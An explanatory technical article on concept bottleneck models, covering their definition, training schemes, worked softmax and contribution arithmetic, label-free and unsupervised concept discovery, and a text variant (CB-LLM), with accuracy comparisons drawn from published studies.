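# Concept bottleneck models: how concept contributions and nearest training examples explain a prediction

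## What a concept bottleneck model is and how it explains a prediction

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first scores an input on a fixed list of concepts that people have named, such as "bone spur" for a knee x-ray or "red head" for a photograph of a bird. It then computes its prediction using only those scores. Most neural networks instead compute their predictions through many intermediate numbers that have no names. The named concepts are meant to let a person follow at least the last part of the calculation.

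Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduce the idea with a radiologist who grades knee x-rays for osteoarthritis alongside a model. Suppose the model gives a knee a severe grade and she asks why. One kind of answer lists concepts, such as narrow joint space and bone spurs, with the amount each added to the grade. That amount is the concept's contribution. Another kind of answer gives the x-ray's nearest neighbours, which are the few training x-rays closest to it, along with the grades radiologists gave them. Doctors often give each other both kinds of reason, which is probably a good part of the appeal.

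Not every concept bottleneck model (CBM) provides both concept contributions and nearest training examples. *Survival Concept-Based Learning Models* (Kirpichenko, Utkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of models that provides both when predicting the time until an event, such as a death or a machine failure. When a model's second step uses a weighted sum over the concepts, the paper lists the concepts' contributions. When the second step weights training cases by their closeness to the new one, the paper shows the nearest cases. This pairing matters because a model that predicts with a weighted sum doesn't use neighbouring cases, so any that are looked up afterwards played no part in the prediction.

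### The definition and its one restriction

Koh and colleagues write the model as $f(g(x))$, where $x$ is the input image. The concept predictor $g$ turns the image into a short list of numbers called concept scores, with one for each concept in the simplest case. The label predictor $f$ turns these scores into the final prediction. Usually $g$ is a deep network too complex for a person to follow step by step, and $f$ is much simpler.

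The function $f$ receives only the concept scores $g(x)$, not the input $x$ itself. Koh and colleagues write that the prediction relies on the input "entirely through the bottleneck". Two x-rays with identical concept scores therefore get identical grades, however different the images look. A hospital's stamp in the corner of the film can change the grade only by changing a concept score. Because the concept scores are the whole input to the last step, an explanation can use the same numbers the model used.

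Explanations fitted to a finished network have no such guarantee. A common method is to run x-rays with and without bone spurs through the network and train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart from the network's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about bone spurs, but the network may not use that information. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, point out that the probe may have picked up a mere correlation between activation and concept. Koh and colleagues add that even with a good probe, it is unclear how to alter the activations to change this one concept without changing the others, which makes it hard to test whether the concept affected the prediction. With a CBM, the radiologist can overwrite the bone-spur score, which is called an intervention, and run $f$ again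 to see the new grade.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should design interpretable models from the start instead of attaching explanations to opaque ones. A CBM only partly meets that standard, because the step from pixels to concepts is as opaque as any other deep network, although the step from concepts to answer can be inspected.

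A concept bottleneck model is built so that its prediction depends on the image only through the concept scores. However, it is an assumption that the correct answer also depends on the image only through the concepts. *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of the field by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), describes what happens when this assumption fails. If the ten concepts on a radiologist's form leave out something that matters for the grade, either the model loses accuracy or the missing information enters the scores for other concepts, which is usually called leakage.

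A concept's contribution to a prediction does not show that the concept causes the patient's disease. Koh and colleagues imagine a model that uses swelling as a concept because swelling and arthritis occur together. Raising the swelling score raises the predicted arthritis grade, but making a knee swell would not cause arthritis.

### From face attributes to the current models

The idea predates the term "concept bottleneck model": Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) used it in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 classifiers for traits that people can describe, such as "mustache", "rosy cheeks" and "flash lighting", and ran both photographs through all of them. A final classifier then compared the two lists of scores without access to the pixels. Online workers provided the labels, producing over 125,000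 confirmed ones in about a month for less than $5,000.

Their paper also contains an early method related to explanation by resemblance. A second set of classifiers scored how closely parts of a face resembled those of 60 reference people, so the system might describe a stranger as having Barack Obama's mouth and Owen Wilson's nose. These similes required no list of named traits, and they reduced the error rate slightly more than the named attributes did.

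Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used an attribute layer to recognise animals that appear nowhere in the training images, which an ordinary classifier cannot do. A person describes the new animal by its attributes, and the system looks for images whose predicted attributes fit. The dataset covers 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes. According to ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), the attribute values are assigned to each class of animal, not to each photograph. The bird data below use the same shortcut.

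Neural networks trained directly from input to answer later overtook earlier concept-based systems in accuracy, which left the impression that using concepts lowers accuracy. Koh and colleagues challenged that impression in 2020. Their method converts almost any network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty that pushes each unit to match its concept. The resulting models were nearly as accurate as ordinary networks at identifying bird species and at least as accurate at grading osteoarthritis from knee X-rays.

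The two datasets they used have become familiar ground for this kind of work, the birds especially:

- **CUB** (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) holds 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes that crowdworkers marked on each picture. Koh and colleagues kept 112 of the attributes and settled each one by majority vote within a species, so a bird can carry the label "striped breast" in a photograph taken from behind.
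- **OAI** (the Osteoarthritis Initiative) supplied them with 36,369 observations of single knees from 4,172 patients. The task is to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a radiologist's measure of severity, from ten concepts such as joint space narrowing and bone spurs, which radiologists scored for the individual knee.

The survey by Knab and colleagues includes two papers on concept bottleneck models from 2020, two from 2021, six from 2022, 11 from 2023, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025. These counts cover only the papers they surveyed, so the trend is more reliable than the totals. More than 80% of the papers deal with images alone, and a linear label predictor is by far the most common choice. The source of the concepts has changed most. Early models needed people to label every concept, whereas many recent ones use a language model to list concepts and a model such as CLIP, which measures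 how well a text matches an image, to score them.

### Logits, sigmoid, linear layer and softmax

Nearly everything a CBM does after the concept predictor is arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. For example, a made-up model could use two concepts, "red head" and "streaked breast", to choose among three species.

The concept predictor looks at a photograph and gives "red head" a score of 2 and "streaked breast" a score of −1. These are logits, which means scores that can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function turns a logit $s$ into a probability between 0 and 1:

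$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

A logit of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5. The logit of 2 for a red head becomes 0.88, and the logit of −1 for a streaked breast becomes 0.27.

For each species, a linear layer then multiplies every concept score by a weight and adds up the results, usually with a constant, which is zero in this example. The concept scores it uses here are logits, as in two of the three training schemes that Koh and colleagues tried on birds. For the woodpecker, the sum is 1 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 3.

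| Species | Weight on "red head" | Weight on "streaked breast" | Class score | Probability after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-headed woodpecker | 1 | −1 | 3 | 0.879 |
| House finch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.119 |
| Song sparrow | −1 | 1 | −3 | 0.002 |

The last column comes from the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

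$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

For the woodpecker that is 20.09 / (20.09 + 2.72 + 0.05), or 0.879.

Now add 5 to all three class scores, so that they become 8, 6 and 2. The probabilities stay exactly where they were. The reason is that $e^{s+5}$ equals $e^5$ times $e^s$, so every term in the fraction, above and below the line, grows by the same factor, and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_k+a}}{\sum_j e^{s_j+a}} = \frac{e^a\,e^{s_k}}{e^a\sum_j e^{s_j}} = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

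This property is called shift invariance. The probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The woodpecker's score is 2 higher than the finch's, which makes the woodpecker $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable, whether the scores are 3 and 1 or 103 and 101. The scores can't be recovered from the probabilities, because infinitely many lists of scores give the same probabilities.

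Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities from a softmax unchanged, but adding a number to a sigmoid's single logit changes its probability. For example, adding 5 to the "red head" logit raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.999. This is because a sigmoid is a softmax over two scores, one of which is fixed at zero, so changing the other always changes the difference between them. For a concept with several possible values, such as wing colour, a model may produce one logit per colour and apply a softmax to them. Two birds can then have the same colour probabilities but different logits, and a label predictor that takes the logits as input may treat the two birds differently.

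### Three questions about an explanation

People who say a CBM "explains" its prediction may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

We can check whether an explanation matches the model's arithmetic by adding up the concept contributions. In the bird model, "red head" gave the woodpecker 2 points and "streaked breast" gave it 1, which add up to the 3 in the table. But the check works only if the explanation uses the same numbers as the model. If we put the probabilities 0.88 and 0.27 into the linear layer instead of the logits and keep the weights, the woodpecker scores 0.61 and the house finch scores 1.15. The finch now scores higher because the streaked-breast logit of −1 counted against it, while a probability of 0.27 counts slightly in its favour. This mistake is easy to make. Kirpichenko and colleagues, for example, train the weighted-sum version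 of their model on logits but compute its explanations from softmax probabilities.

A model's concept contributions can add up exactly even if its concept scores don't measure what their names say. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied CBMs made by adding a concept layer to an already trained, frozen network. They replaced the learned concept layer with one that had random weights, whose outputs correspond to no concept, and found that the models could still reach competitive accuracy. With enough random mixtures of the network's activations, the label predictor can in effect undo the mixing and work from the original activations. Someone could label any of these random outputs "red head" and multiply it by its weight, and the contributions would still add up exactly. High accuracy on species is therefore weak evidence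 that the concept names are right. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) attributes the problem to the architecture, because most CBM designs do nothing to ensure that the model detects its concepts correctly or that the scores carry no unintended information.

The word "faithful" is ambiguous here because researchers use it both for an explanation that agrees with the model's computation and for a score that agrees with its concept. The random model is faithful only in the first sense.

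Finding out whether the explanation helps a person decide requires experiments with people. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants, one on spotting fraudulent emails and one on telling two species of sparrow apart. Some participants worked alone, some saw only the model's answer, and others also saw its concepts, with or without the ability to change them. On the emails, people who saw the concepts were no more accurate overall than people who saw only the answer. On the sparrows, where the task was less familiar and the concepts were easier to see, people who actually changed concept values did better than those who saw only the answer.

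## How the concept layer is built, with and without human labels

Training a concept bottleneck model (CBM) takes more data than training an ordinary classifier, because the concept predictor needs a label for every concept. Most datasets label only the final answer, so people who build CBMs today usually get concept labels from another model, or look for concepts inside a pretrained vision network without using labels. This choice affects how accurately a concept's name describes what its score measures. A concept predictor learns to reproduce its labels, so if the "red head" label records CLIP's similarity score between a photograph and the words "red head", the predictor's score will measure roughly that similarity.

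### Three ways to train with human labels

Koh and colleagues compared three training methods. The $i$-th training image is $x^{(i)}$, its concept labels are $c^{(i)}$, and its correct answer is $y^{(i)}$. A loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets further from the truth. Each concept $j$ has a loss $L_{C_j}$, and the final answer has a loss $L_Y$.

Independent training fits the two parts of the model separately:

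$$\hat g=\arg\min_g\sum_{i,j}L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\,c_j^{(i)}\big)\qquad \hat f=\arg\min_f\sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}),\,y^{(i)}\big)$$

The label predictor $f$ is trained on the radiologists' concept labels, not on the output of the concept predictor $g$. Those labels are not available once the model is in use, so $f$ takes the scores from $g$ as input, including any errors in them.

Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way, but then trains $f$ on the scores that $g$ produces:

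$$\hat f=\arg\min_f\sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x^{(i)})),\,y^{(i)}\big)$$

This lets $f$ adapt to the weaknesses of $g$. If $g$ is poor at spotting calcification, $f$ can learn to give calcification little weight.

Joint training fits both parts at once:

$$\hat f,\hat g=\arg\min_{f,g}\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\,y^{(i)}\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\,c_j^{(i)}\big)\Big]$$

In joint training, a wrong grade can change the concept predictor as well. The weight of a concept error relative to an error in the answer is set by $\lambda$. Suppose one version of a model has an answer loss of 0.50 and a total concept loss of 0.20, while another has 0.40 for both. With $\lambda=1$, the total losses are 0.70 and 0.80, so training favors the first version. With $\lambda=0.1$, they are 0.52 and 0.44, so it favors the second, even though its concept scores are worse. Joint training approaches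 ordinary training with no concepts as $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, and the sequential method as $\lambda$ grows very large.

Koh and colleagues chose the $\lambda$ that gave the most accurate answers while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds. The formula adds up the losses of all 112 bird concepts, so even a $\lambda$ of 0.01 gives the average concept loss a weight of 1.12.

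These were their results in 2020. Species error is the share of bird photographs the model misidentified. The knee columns give the root-mean-square error (RMSE), a typical distance between the predicted value and the radiologist's.

| Training | CUB species error | CUB concept error | OAI grade error | OAI concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.240 | 0.034 | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 0.243 | 0.034 | 0.418 | 0.527 |
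| Joint | 0.199 | 0.031 | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 0.175 | 0.093 | 0.441 | 0.680 |

The ordinary network has no concept scores, so its concept errors come from linear probes on its activations.

On the birds, joint training recovered most of the accuracy lost by adding the concept layer. Another network in the same experiment predicted the bird concepts as a side task, without using them to predict the species, and had the lowest species error, 0.162. So the concept labels seem to have improved accuracy on the birds, while forcing the answer through the concepts reduced it.

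The label predictor $f$ is a single linear layer for the birds, so a concept's contribution is its weight times its score. For the knees, $f$ is a small three-layer network, so multiplying a weight by a score does not give a concept's contribution.

All CUB photographs of a bird species share the same 112 concept labels, so independent training gives $f$ at most 200 different lists of concepts. The shared labels also mean that $g$ could get every training label right by identifying the species and outputting that species' attributes, without using the wing itself to predict wing colour. The low concept error on CUB can't rule this out. This is less of a risk with the knee labels, because two knees with the same grade can have different concepts.

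Labelling by class remains a popular shortcut because it takes so little work. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) uses it for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The classes come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words from general to specific, so each image can inherit labels from a set of 55 broad concepts such as "plant", "tool" and "vehicle". This works well enough for concepts that hold for a whole class, but not for details that vary between images, such as whether a particular car is muddy.

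### Hard scores, probabilities and logits

A builder also has to decide in what form the concept scores reach the label predictor. A hard score is 1 if the concept predictor finds the concept more likely than not, and 0 otherwise. The alternatives are to pass on the probability or the logit. Here is what each would look like for "red head" in three made-up photographs:

| Photograph | Logit | Probability | Hard score |
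|---|---|---|---|
| Red head in full sun | 6 | 0.998 | 1 |
| Head in deep shade | 0.2 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Plain brown head | −6 | 0.002 | 0 |

With hard scores, the shaded bird counts as fully red-headed, but a slightly darker photograph could change its score to 0. The sunlit bird counts for a little under twice as much as the shaded one with probabilities, and 30 times as much with logits. The brown bird's logit counts against red-headed species, just as the streaked-breast logit counted against the house finch, but the brown bird's probability and hard score have almost no effect.

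In Koh and colleagues' bird models, independent training gives $f$ the hard human labels, and the other two methods give it logits. The independent model's $f$ is trained on zeros and ones, so it needs scores between 0 and 1 when in use and can't be relied on to handle a logit of 6. Probabilities and logits usually make a CBM more accurate than hard scores do, partly because they can carry information beyond the named concept.

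### Label-free CBM, step by step

Human labels for hundreds of concepts are expensive, and nobody has them for ImageNet. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses two models instead of human labelers. GPT-3, a language model, proposes the concepts, and CLIP scores them. The method starts from a trained image network, called the backbone, and keeps its weights fixed. For an image $x$, the backbone produces a list of numbers $z(x)$, the image's features.

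"Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models" first asks GPT-3 for three things about every class: the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Each prompt includes two examples of good answers and is run twice. The pooled results form a long and rather messy list.

Five filters then clean up the list. The first deletes any concept longer than 30 characters. The second deletes concepts that are too close to a class name, since "it looks like a lemon" doesn't explain why the model predicted "lemon". This filter converts each phrase to a vector and deletes concepts whose cosine similarity to a class name is above 0.85, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. The third removes near-duplicates, with a cut-off of 0.9 between two concepts. The fourth deletes a concept if even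 the five training images that match it best match it poorly according to CLIP. The fifth is applied after the concept layer is built.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses the first three of these filters, with the same thresholds, to select concepts for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. A language model proposed about 26 concepts per class on average, and about 17 remained after filtering.

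To train the concept predictor without human labels, Oikarinen and colleagues use CLIP, which compares an image with a text by turning each into a vector and taking the dot product. They compute this dot product for every training image and every concept, and store the results in a table $P$. Column $j$ then replaces the human labels for concept $j$. Labels that come from a model in this way are called surrogate labels, and these ones include CLIP's mistakes.

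The concept predictor itself is one matrix applied to the features, $g(x)=W_c\,z(x)$. Training adjusts $W_c$ until the scores for concept $j$ rise and fall across the training images in step with column $j$ of the table. Let $q_j$ be the list of the concept's scores on all training images. Both lists are first rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, marked with a bar below, and then every entry is cubed:

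$$\text{sim}_j=\frac{\bar q_j^{\,3}\cdot\bar P_j^{\,3}}{\lVert\bar q_j^{\,3}\rVert\,\lVert\bar P_j^{\,3}\rVert}$$

Cubing gives the clearest examples the most weight. An image two standard deviations above average gets a value of 8, while one half a standard deviation above average gets 0.125. To score well, the new unit has to respond to the same few images that CLIP matches most strongly with the concept. Its responses to ambiguous images near the average hardly affect the score. The fifth filter then drops every concept whose similarity on held-out images is below 0.45.

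The extra step, instead of using CLIP's match scores directly as concept scores, lets the method work with any backbone, including one trained without text.

The last step trains a linear label predictor with a penalty on the size of its weights, which drives most of them to exactly zero. Oikarinen and colleagues set the penalty so that each class keeps 25 to 35 concepts. On ImageNet, their model has 4,505 concepts and classifies 71.95% of images correctly, against 76.13% for the standard network. A version with the same limit on the number of weights but no concepts reached 74.35%, so nearly half of the lost accuracy comes from that limit and the rest from the concept layer. On CUB's bird images, the method found 211 concepts without using the dataset's attributes and reached 74.31%, against 76.70% for the standard network.

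There is a weakness in this design that is easy to miss. The concept predictor is one matrix and the label predictor is another, so the whole calculation is

$$W_F\,(W_c\,z)=(W_F W_c)\,z$$

If the concept predictor and the last layer are both linear, each is a matrix (leaving out the constant term). Their product is a single matrix, so the model is a linear classifier on the backbone's features. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this the linearity problem, and found that such models still scored above 85% on 100 ImageNet classes when random strings of letters replaced the concepts. Label-free CBM's sparse last layer limits the effect somewhat, but its 4,505 concepts outnumber the backbone's 2,048 features, so the concept layer isn't much of a bottleneck. Tapli and colleagues address the linearity problem by making the concept predictor a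 small network with a non-linear step in the middle, so that the two parts no longer merge into one matrix.

### Labels from other datasets and from an object detector

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) takes its labels from datasets that people had already annotated for other purposes. To add "striped" to a trained network, a builder fits a probe, as described in the first section, on images with and without stripes. The probe supplies the direction in feature space that separates the two groups, and here the label predictor has to use its output. If $v_j$ is the direction for concept $j$, the score measures how far the image's features extend along it:

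$$g_j(x)=\frac{z(x)\cdot v_j}{\lVert v_j\rVert^2}$$

With features $(3,4)$ and a concept direction $(1,1)$, for example, the score is $7/2=3.5$.

Concept labels often come from Broden, which merges five datasets and covers colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes, mostly labelled pixel by pixel (*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, 2017). These labels need checking, because *Hide and Seek* (2026) found wrongly labelled concepts in the cropped version of Broden that comes with the Post-hoc CBM code.

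If no dataset covers a concept, the builder can use CLIP's vector for the concept's name as the direction, but then the backbone has to be CLIP's image network. Oikarinen and colleagues list the method's accuracy on CUB as 59.6%, compared with 76.7% for the standard network. A hybrid version recovers accuracy by adding a second route from the features to the answer that bypasses the named concepts. This breaks the restriction that defines a CBM, so a list of concept contributions accounts for only part of the prediction.

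*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) gets its concept labels from an object detector. A language model first proposes concepts for each class, as in Label-free CBM. Grounding DINO, a model that draws boxes around whatever a text describes, then searches each training image for those concepts. An image gets a 1 for each concept detected with enough confidence and a 0 for the rest. The method discards concepts that are never detected. This removes suggestions that no one could see in a photograph, such as "loud music", which Label-free CBM had included.

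Because each label comes with a box, training can also use location. Srivastava and colleagues crop some images to a single box and label the crop with only that box's concept. They then follow the sequential method, training the concept predictor on the 0s and 1s and freezing it. They rescale each concept's logits by their mean and variance over the training set, then train a sparse linear layer on the rescaled logits. After rescaling, a score of 0 means the concept is "about average", not "absent".

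The detector searches an image only for the concepts proposed for that image's class. If the language model lists "red head" for the woodpecker but not for the house finch, every house finch in the training set gets a 0 for "red head", even if its head is red. The class label thus leaks into the concept labels, much as it does when CUB's concept labels are assigned by species.

Srivastava and colleagues also argue that accuracy figures mean little unless we know how many concepts each class may use. With an average of five concepts per class and a ResNet-50 backbone, their model reaches 73.15% on ImageNet and Label-free CBM reaches 60.30%. Averaged over six limits from 5 to 30 concepts, the figures are 73.98% and 67.92%. Label-free CBM evidently needs the longer lists to do well, which makes its explanations harder to read.

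### Concepts discovered first and named afterwards

All of these methods begin with a list of words, but the backbone may not represent what those words describe. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) introduces UCBM, which first finds recurring patterns in the backbone's features and leaves their interpretation for later.

They stack the features of many images into a matrix $A$, with one row per image, and approximate it as a product:

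$$A\approx U C^{\top}$$

Each column of $C$ is a direction in feature space that becomes a concept, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept an image contains. No entry may be negative, so the method has to build each image's features by adding parts. Concept 1985, which it found on ImageNet, seems to correspond to a saw blade. When Schrodi and colleagues removed the blade from a picture of a chainsaw, the picture's similarity to that concept fell sharply.

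UCBM also limits how many concepts take part in each prediction. It subtracts a learned offset from every score and sets any negative result to zero. With an offset of 0.2, a score of 0.3 becomes 0.1 and a score of 0.15 becomes 0. On ImageNet, about 21 of the 3,000 concepts remain for a typical image, and the model reaches 79.03% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for the original network. Label-free CBM on the same network reached 78.09% and used about 4,238 of its 4,521 concepts per image. It used so many because, although each class uses only 25 to 35 concepts, the 1,000 classes together draw on nearly the whole list.

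*DCBM* (Prasse, Knab and colleagues, 2024) finds concepts in regions of images. A segmentation model cuts training images into regions, such as a leg, a wheel or a patch of sky. CLIP turns each region into a vector, and a clustering method sorts the vectors into 2,048 groups. The centre of each group is a concept. For ImageNet, 50 images per class, about 4% of the training set, are enough to find the concepts.

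Prasse and colleagues name each concept by picking the closest match from a list of common English words. The names can be strange. In one picture of an ice hockey game, the important concepts included "ice" and "stick" but also "thirds", presumably because a hockey game has three periods. For a picture of an ambulance, the second most important concept was "stethoscope", though the picture didn't show one. The researchers advise readers to trust the example images more than the names. With their strongest backbone, a large CLIP model, DCBM reaches 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.9% for a linear classifier on the same features. The gap is smaller on CUB, with 82.4% against 85.7%.

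*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) tries to keep the list of concepts short. It starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a backbone's features from a large dictionary of patterns while using only a few patterns at a time. The dictionary for images holds 8,192 unnamed patterns. The method also trains an ordinary classifier on the same backbone to act as a teacher, then picks patterns one at a time until a model that uses only those patterns can imitate the teacher.

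In each round, they measure what the patterns chosen so far fail to explain. For every image, the residual $R$ is the teacher's output minus the best linear prediction from the current patterns. A candidate pattern $j$, with activations $c_j$ across the images, gets the score

$$s_j=\frac{\lVert c_j^{\top}R\rVert}{\lVert c_j\rVert}$$

The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose there are four images and one class, "golf ball", and the residuals are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the scores from the current patterns are too low for the first two images and too high for the others. A pattern that is active only on the first two scores $2/\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. A pattern that is equally active on all four scores 0, because it doesn't distinguish between them. To save time, Stammer and colleagues consider only patterns that are active in parts of the image that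 the teacher relies on and the current model misses. In one of their runs, this added a pattern for small spheres, which improved the recognition of golf balls.

They then retrain the label predictor while randomly cutting the list short, so that it learns to predict from the first five concepts, the first twenty, or all of them. When classifying a new image, it can add concepts one by one and stop once its confidence is high enough. Two concepts were enough to pass 90% confidence for a gorilla, whereas a difficult picture of a polar bear needed 14 to reach 95%.

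The last step is naming the concepts. An automated agent edits or generates images to test, for instance, whether a concept depends on an object's colour or its shape. This is practical for a few dozen concepts but wouldn't be for thousands. Stammer and colleagues still recommend that a person check the names before anyone relies on them, though they didn't require this check in their own experiments.

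AnyBottle needed 34 concepts for ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes and 166 for 102 kinds of flower, and was slightly more accurate than its teacher on both. Skin lesions were harder, requiring 447 concepts for seven classes, and accuracy was 2.2 points below the teacher's. When the researchers switched from continuous to hard scores, the model needed more concepts on every dataset. Because the teacher guides the selection of concepts, the model will inherit any shortcut the teacher relies on.

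The table sets these models side by side.

| Model | Source of the concept labels | Dataset | Concepts | Accuracy | Same backbone without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | People, by species | CUB | 112 | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| Post-hoc CBM | Datasets that people had annotated | CUB | 112 | 59.6% | 76.7% |
| Label-free CBM | CLIP similarities | ImageNet | 4,505 | 71.95% | 76.13% |
| VLG-CBM | Object detector | ImageNet | 5 per class | 73.15% | 76.13% |
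| UCBM | None; patterns in features | ImageNet | 3,000 (21 per image) | 79.03% | 80.9% |
| DCBM | None; clusters of image regions | ImageNet | 2,048 | 77.9% | 83.9% |
| AnyBottle | None; autoencoder patterns | 102 flowers | 166 | 1.1 points above teacher | Teacher |

Comparisons within a row of this table are safer than comparisons between rows, because the backbones differ and a better backbone raises every number. AnyBottle's short concept lists also come from tasks with at most 102 classes, so we can't infer from them how many concepts it would need for all of ImageNet. But a concept layer no longer has to reduce accuracy much. In Prasse and colleagues' comparison, LaBo, an earlier model that uses concepts from GPT-3, gets 84.0% on ImageNet with the large CLIP backbone, practically the same as the linear classifier's 83.9%.

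### A concept bottleneck for text

The label-free method can be applied to text with few changes. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) presents CB-LLM, which sorts texts into classes, such as positive and negative restaurant reviews. ChatGPT proposes concepts for each class, such as "overpriced", "amazing flavors" and "generous portion sizes" for restaurant reviews. The lists range from 208 concepts for film reviews to 476 for a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes.

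The concept labels come from a sentence-embedding model, which turns each text and each concept into a vector. The dot product of the two vectors is the concept's score for that text. Sun and colleagues then correct these scores using the text's true class. They keep a score only if it is positive and ChatGPT proposed the concept for that class, and set all other scores to zero. They train a language model and its concept layer to match the corrected scores, set negative outputs to zero, and add a final sparse linear layer.

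The correction improved accuracy by about 3.5 points on average. With it, CB-LLM scored 94.07% on film reviews, compared with 94.62% for an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa, the language model CB-LLM builds on. On a large set of Yelp reviews, CB-LLM scored 98.06% and RoBERTa scored 97.78%.

But the correction can also make the labels wrong. For example, a review might praise the lobster but complain about the price and be negative overall. If ChatGPT proposed "amazing flavors" as a concept for positive reviews, the corrected label for that concept is zero, even though the review says the food was good. Over many such reviews, the concept layer may learn to score "amazing flavors in a positive review" instead. That would raise prediction accuracy but make the concept's name less accurate. VLG-CBM has the same tradeoff, but it is more direct here because the correct class label overwrites the concept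 score.

Having a language model judge every concept in every text would avoid this, but it would take much longer. The encyclopedia set has 560,000 training texts, so judging 476 concepts would take more than 266 million queries. Sun and colleagues' embedding method labelled their largest datasets in about 1.6 hours, whereas an 8-billion-parameter language model took 8.8 hours to label 1,000 texts.

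Another version, based on the language model Llama 3, generates text. Choosing the next word takes far more information than any list of concepts can hold, so this version has unnamed units alongside the named ones. To keep the concepts out of the unnamed units, a small classifier is trained to detect them there, while the units are trained to prevent it from doing so. The next word still depends on both kinds of unit, so this version isn't strictly a bottleneck.

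*Concept Layers* (2025) criticises CB-LLM for depending on an outside language model for its concepts, for working on one task at a time, and for placing the concepts only at the last layer. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) addresses the last of these by putting concept stages at several layers, and compares its method with CB-LLM on AG News, a set of news articles on four topics.

AnyBottle classifies the same news articles without a concept list from ChatGPT. Its concepts are patterns that a sparse autoencoder finds in the language model Gemma. With about 94 of them, it reaches 90.4% accuracy, within 0.2 points of its teacher. CB-LLM reaches 94.5% on these articles with 216 concepts, but it also retrains its underlying language model, while AnyBottle leaves its underlying model unchanged.

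## How each concept's contribution to a prediction is calculated

When a CBM ends in a single linear layer, a concept's contribution to a class is its weight for that class times its score. Oikarinen and colleagues standardise the scores first. They take the raw score $r_j$ of concept $j$, subtract its average $m_j$ over the training images and divide by its standard deviation $d_j$. With $w_{kj}$ as the weight of concept $j$ for class $k$, the standardised score $s_j$ and the contribution $a_{kj}$ are

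$$s_j=\frac{r_j-m_j}{d_j}\qquad a_{kj}=w_{kj}\,s_j$$

A standardised score of 2 means two standard deviations above the average training image. The logit of class $k$ is the sum of the contributions plus a constant $b_k$, called the bias:

$$\ell_k=b_k+\sum_j a_{kj}$$

This sum is exact, so the list of contributions accounts for the whole logit. Here is a made-up bird and a model with three species and no bias:

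| Concept | Score | Weights for A, B, C | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Contribution to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red head | 2.0 | 1.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| White belly | 0.5 | 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Rosy breast | −1.0 | −0.8, 0, 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | −1.2 |
| **Logit** | | | 3.9 | 0.65 | −0.3 |
| **Probability** | | | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The model predicts species A, mostly because of the red head. If we set the red-head score to its average of 0, the logits become 0.9, 0.45 and −1.1, and the probability of A falls from 0.95 to about 0.56.

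Contributions add up in logits but not in probabilities. Setting only the red head to its average lowers the probability of A by 0.38, and setting only the rosy breast to its average lowers it by 0.11. Setting both to their averages lowers it by 0.66, more than the 0.49 total of the two separate drops.

### Why a missing concept can count in favour

The bird has no rosy breast, yet that concept adds 0.8 to the score for species A. The bird's score on the concept is below average and species A's weight on it is negative, so the product is positive. Oikarinen and colleagues give a real example in which their model identified a red-headed woodpecker mainly by "a red head", and the absence of "a rosy breast" increased its confidence. Their charts label this contribution "NOT a rosy breast".

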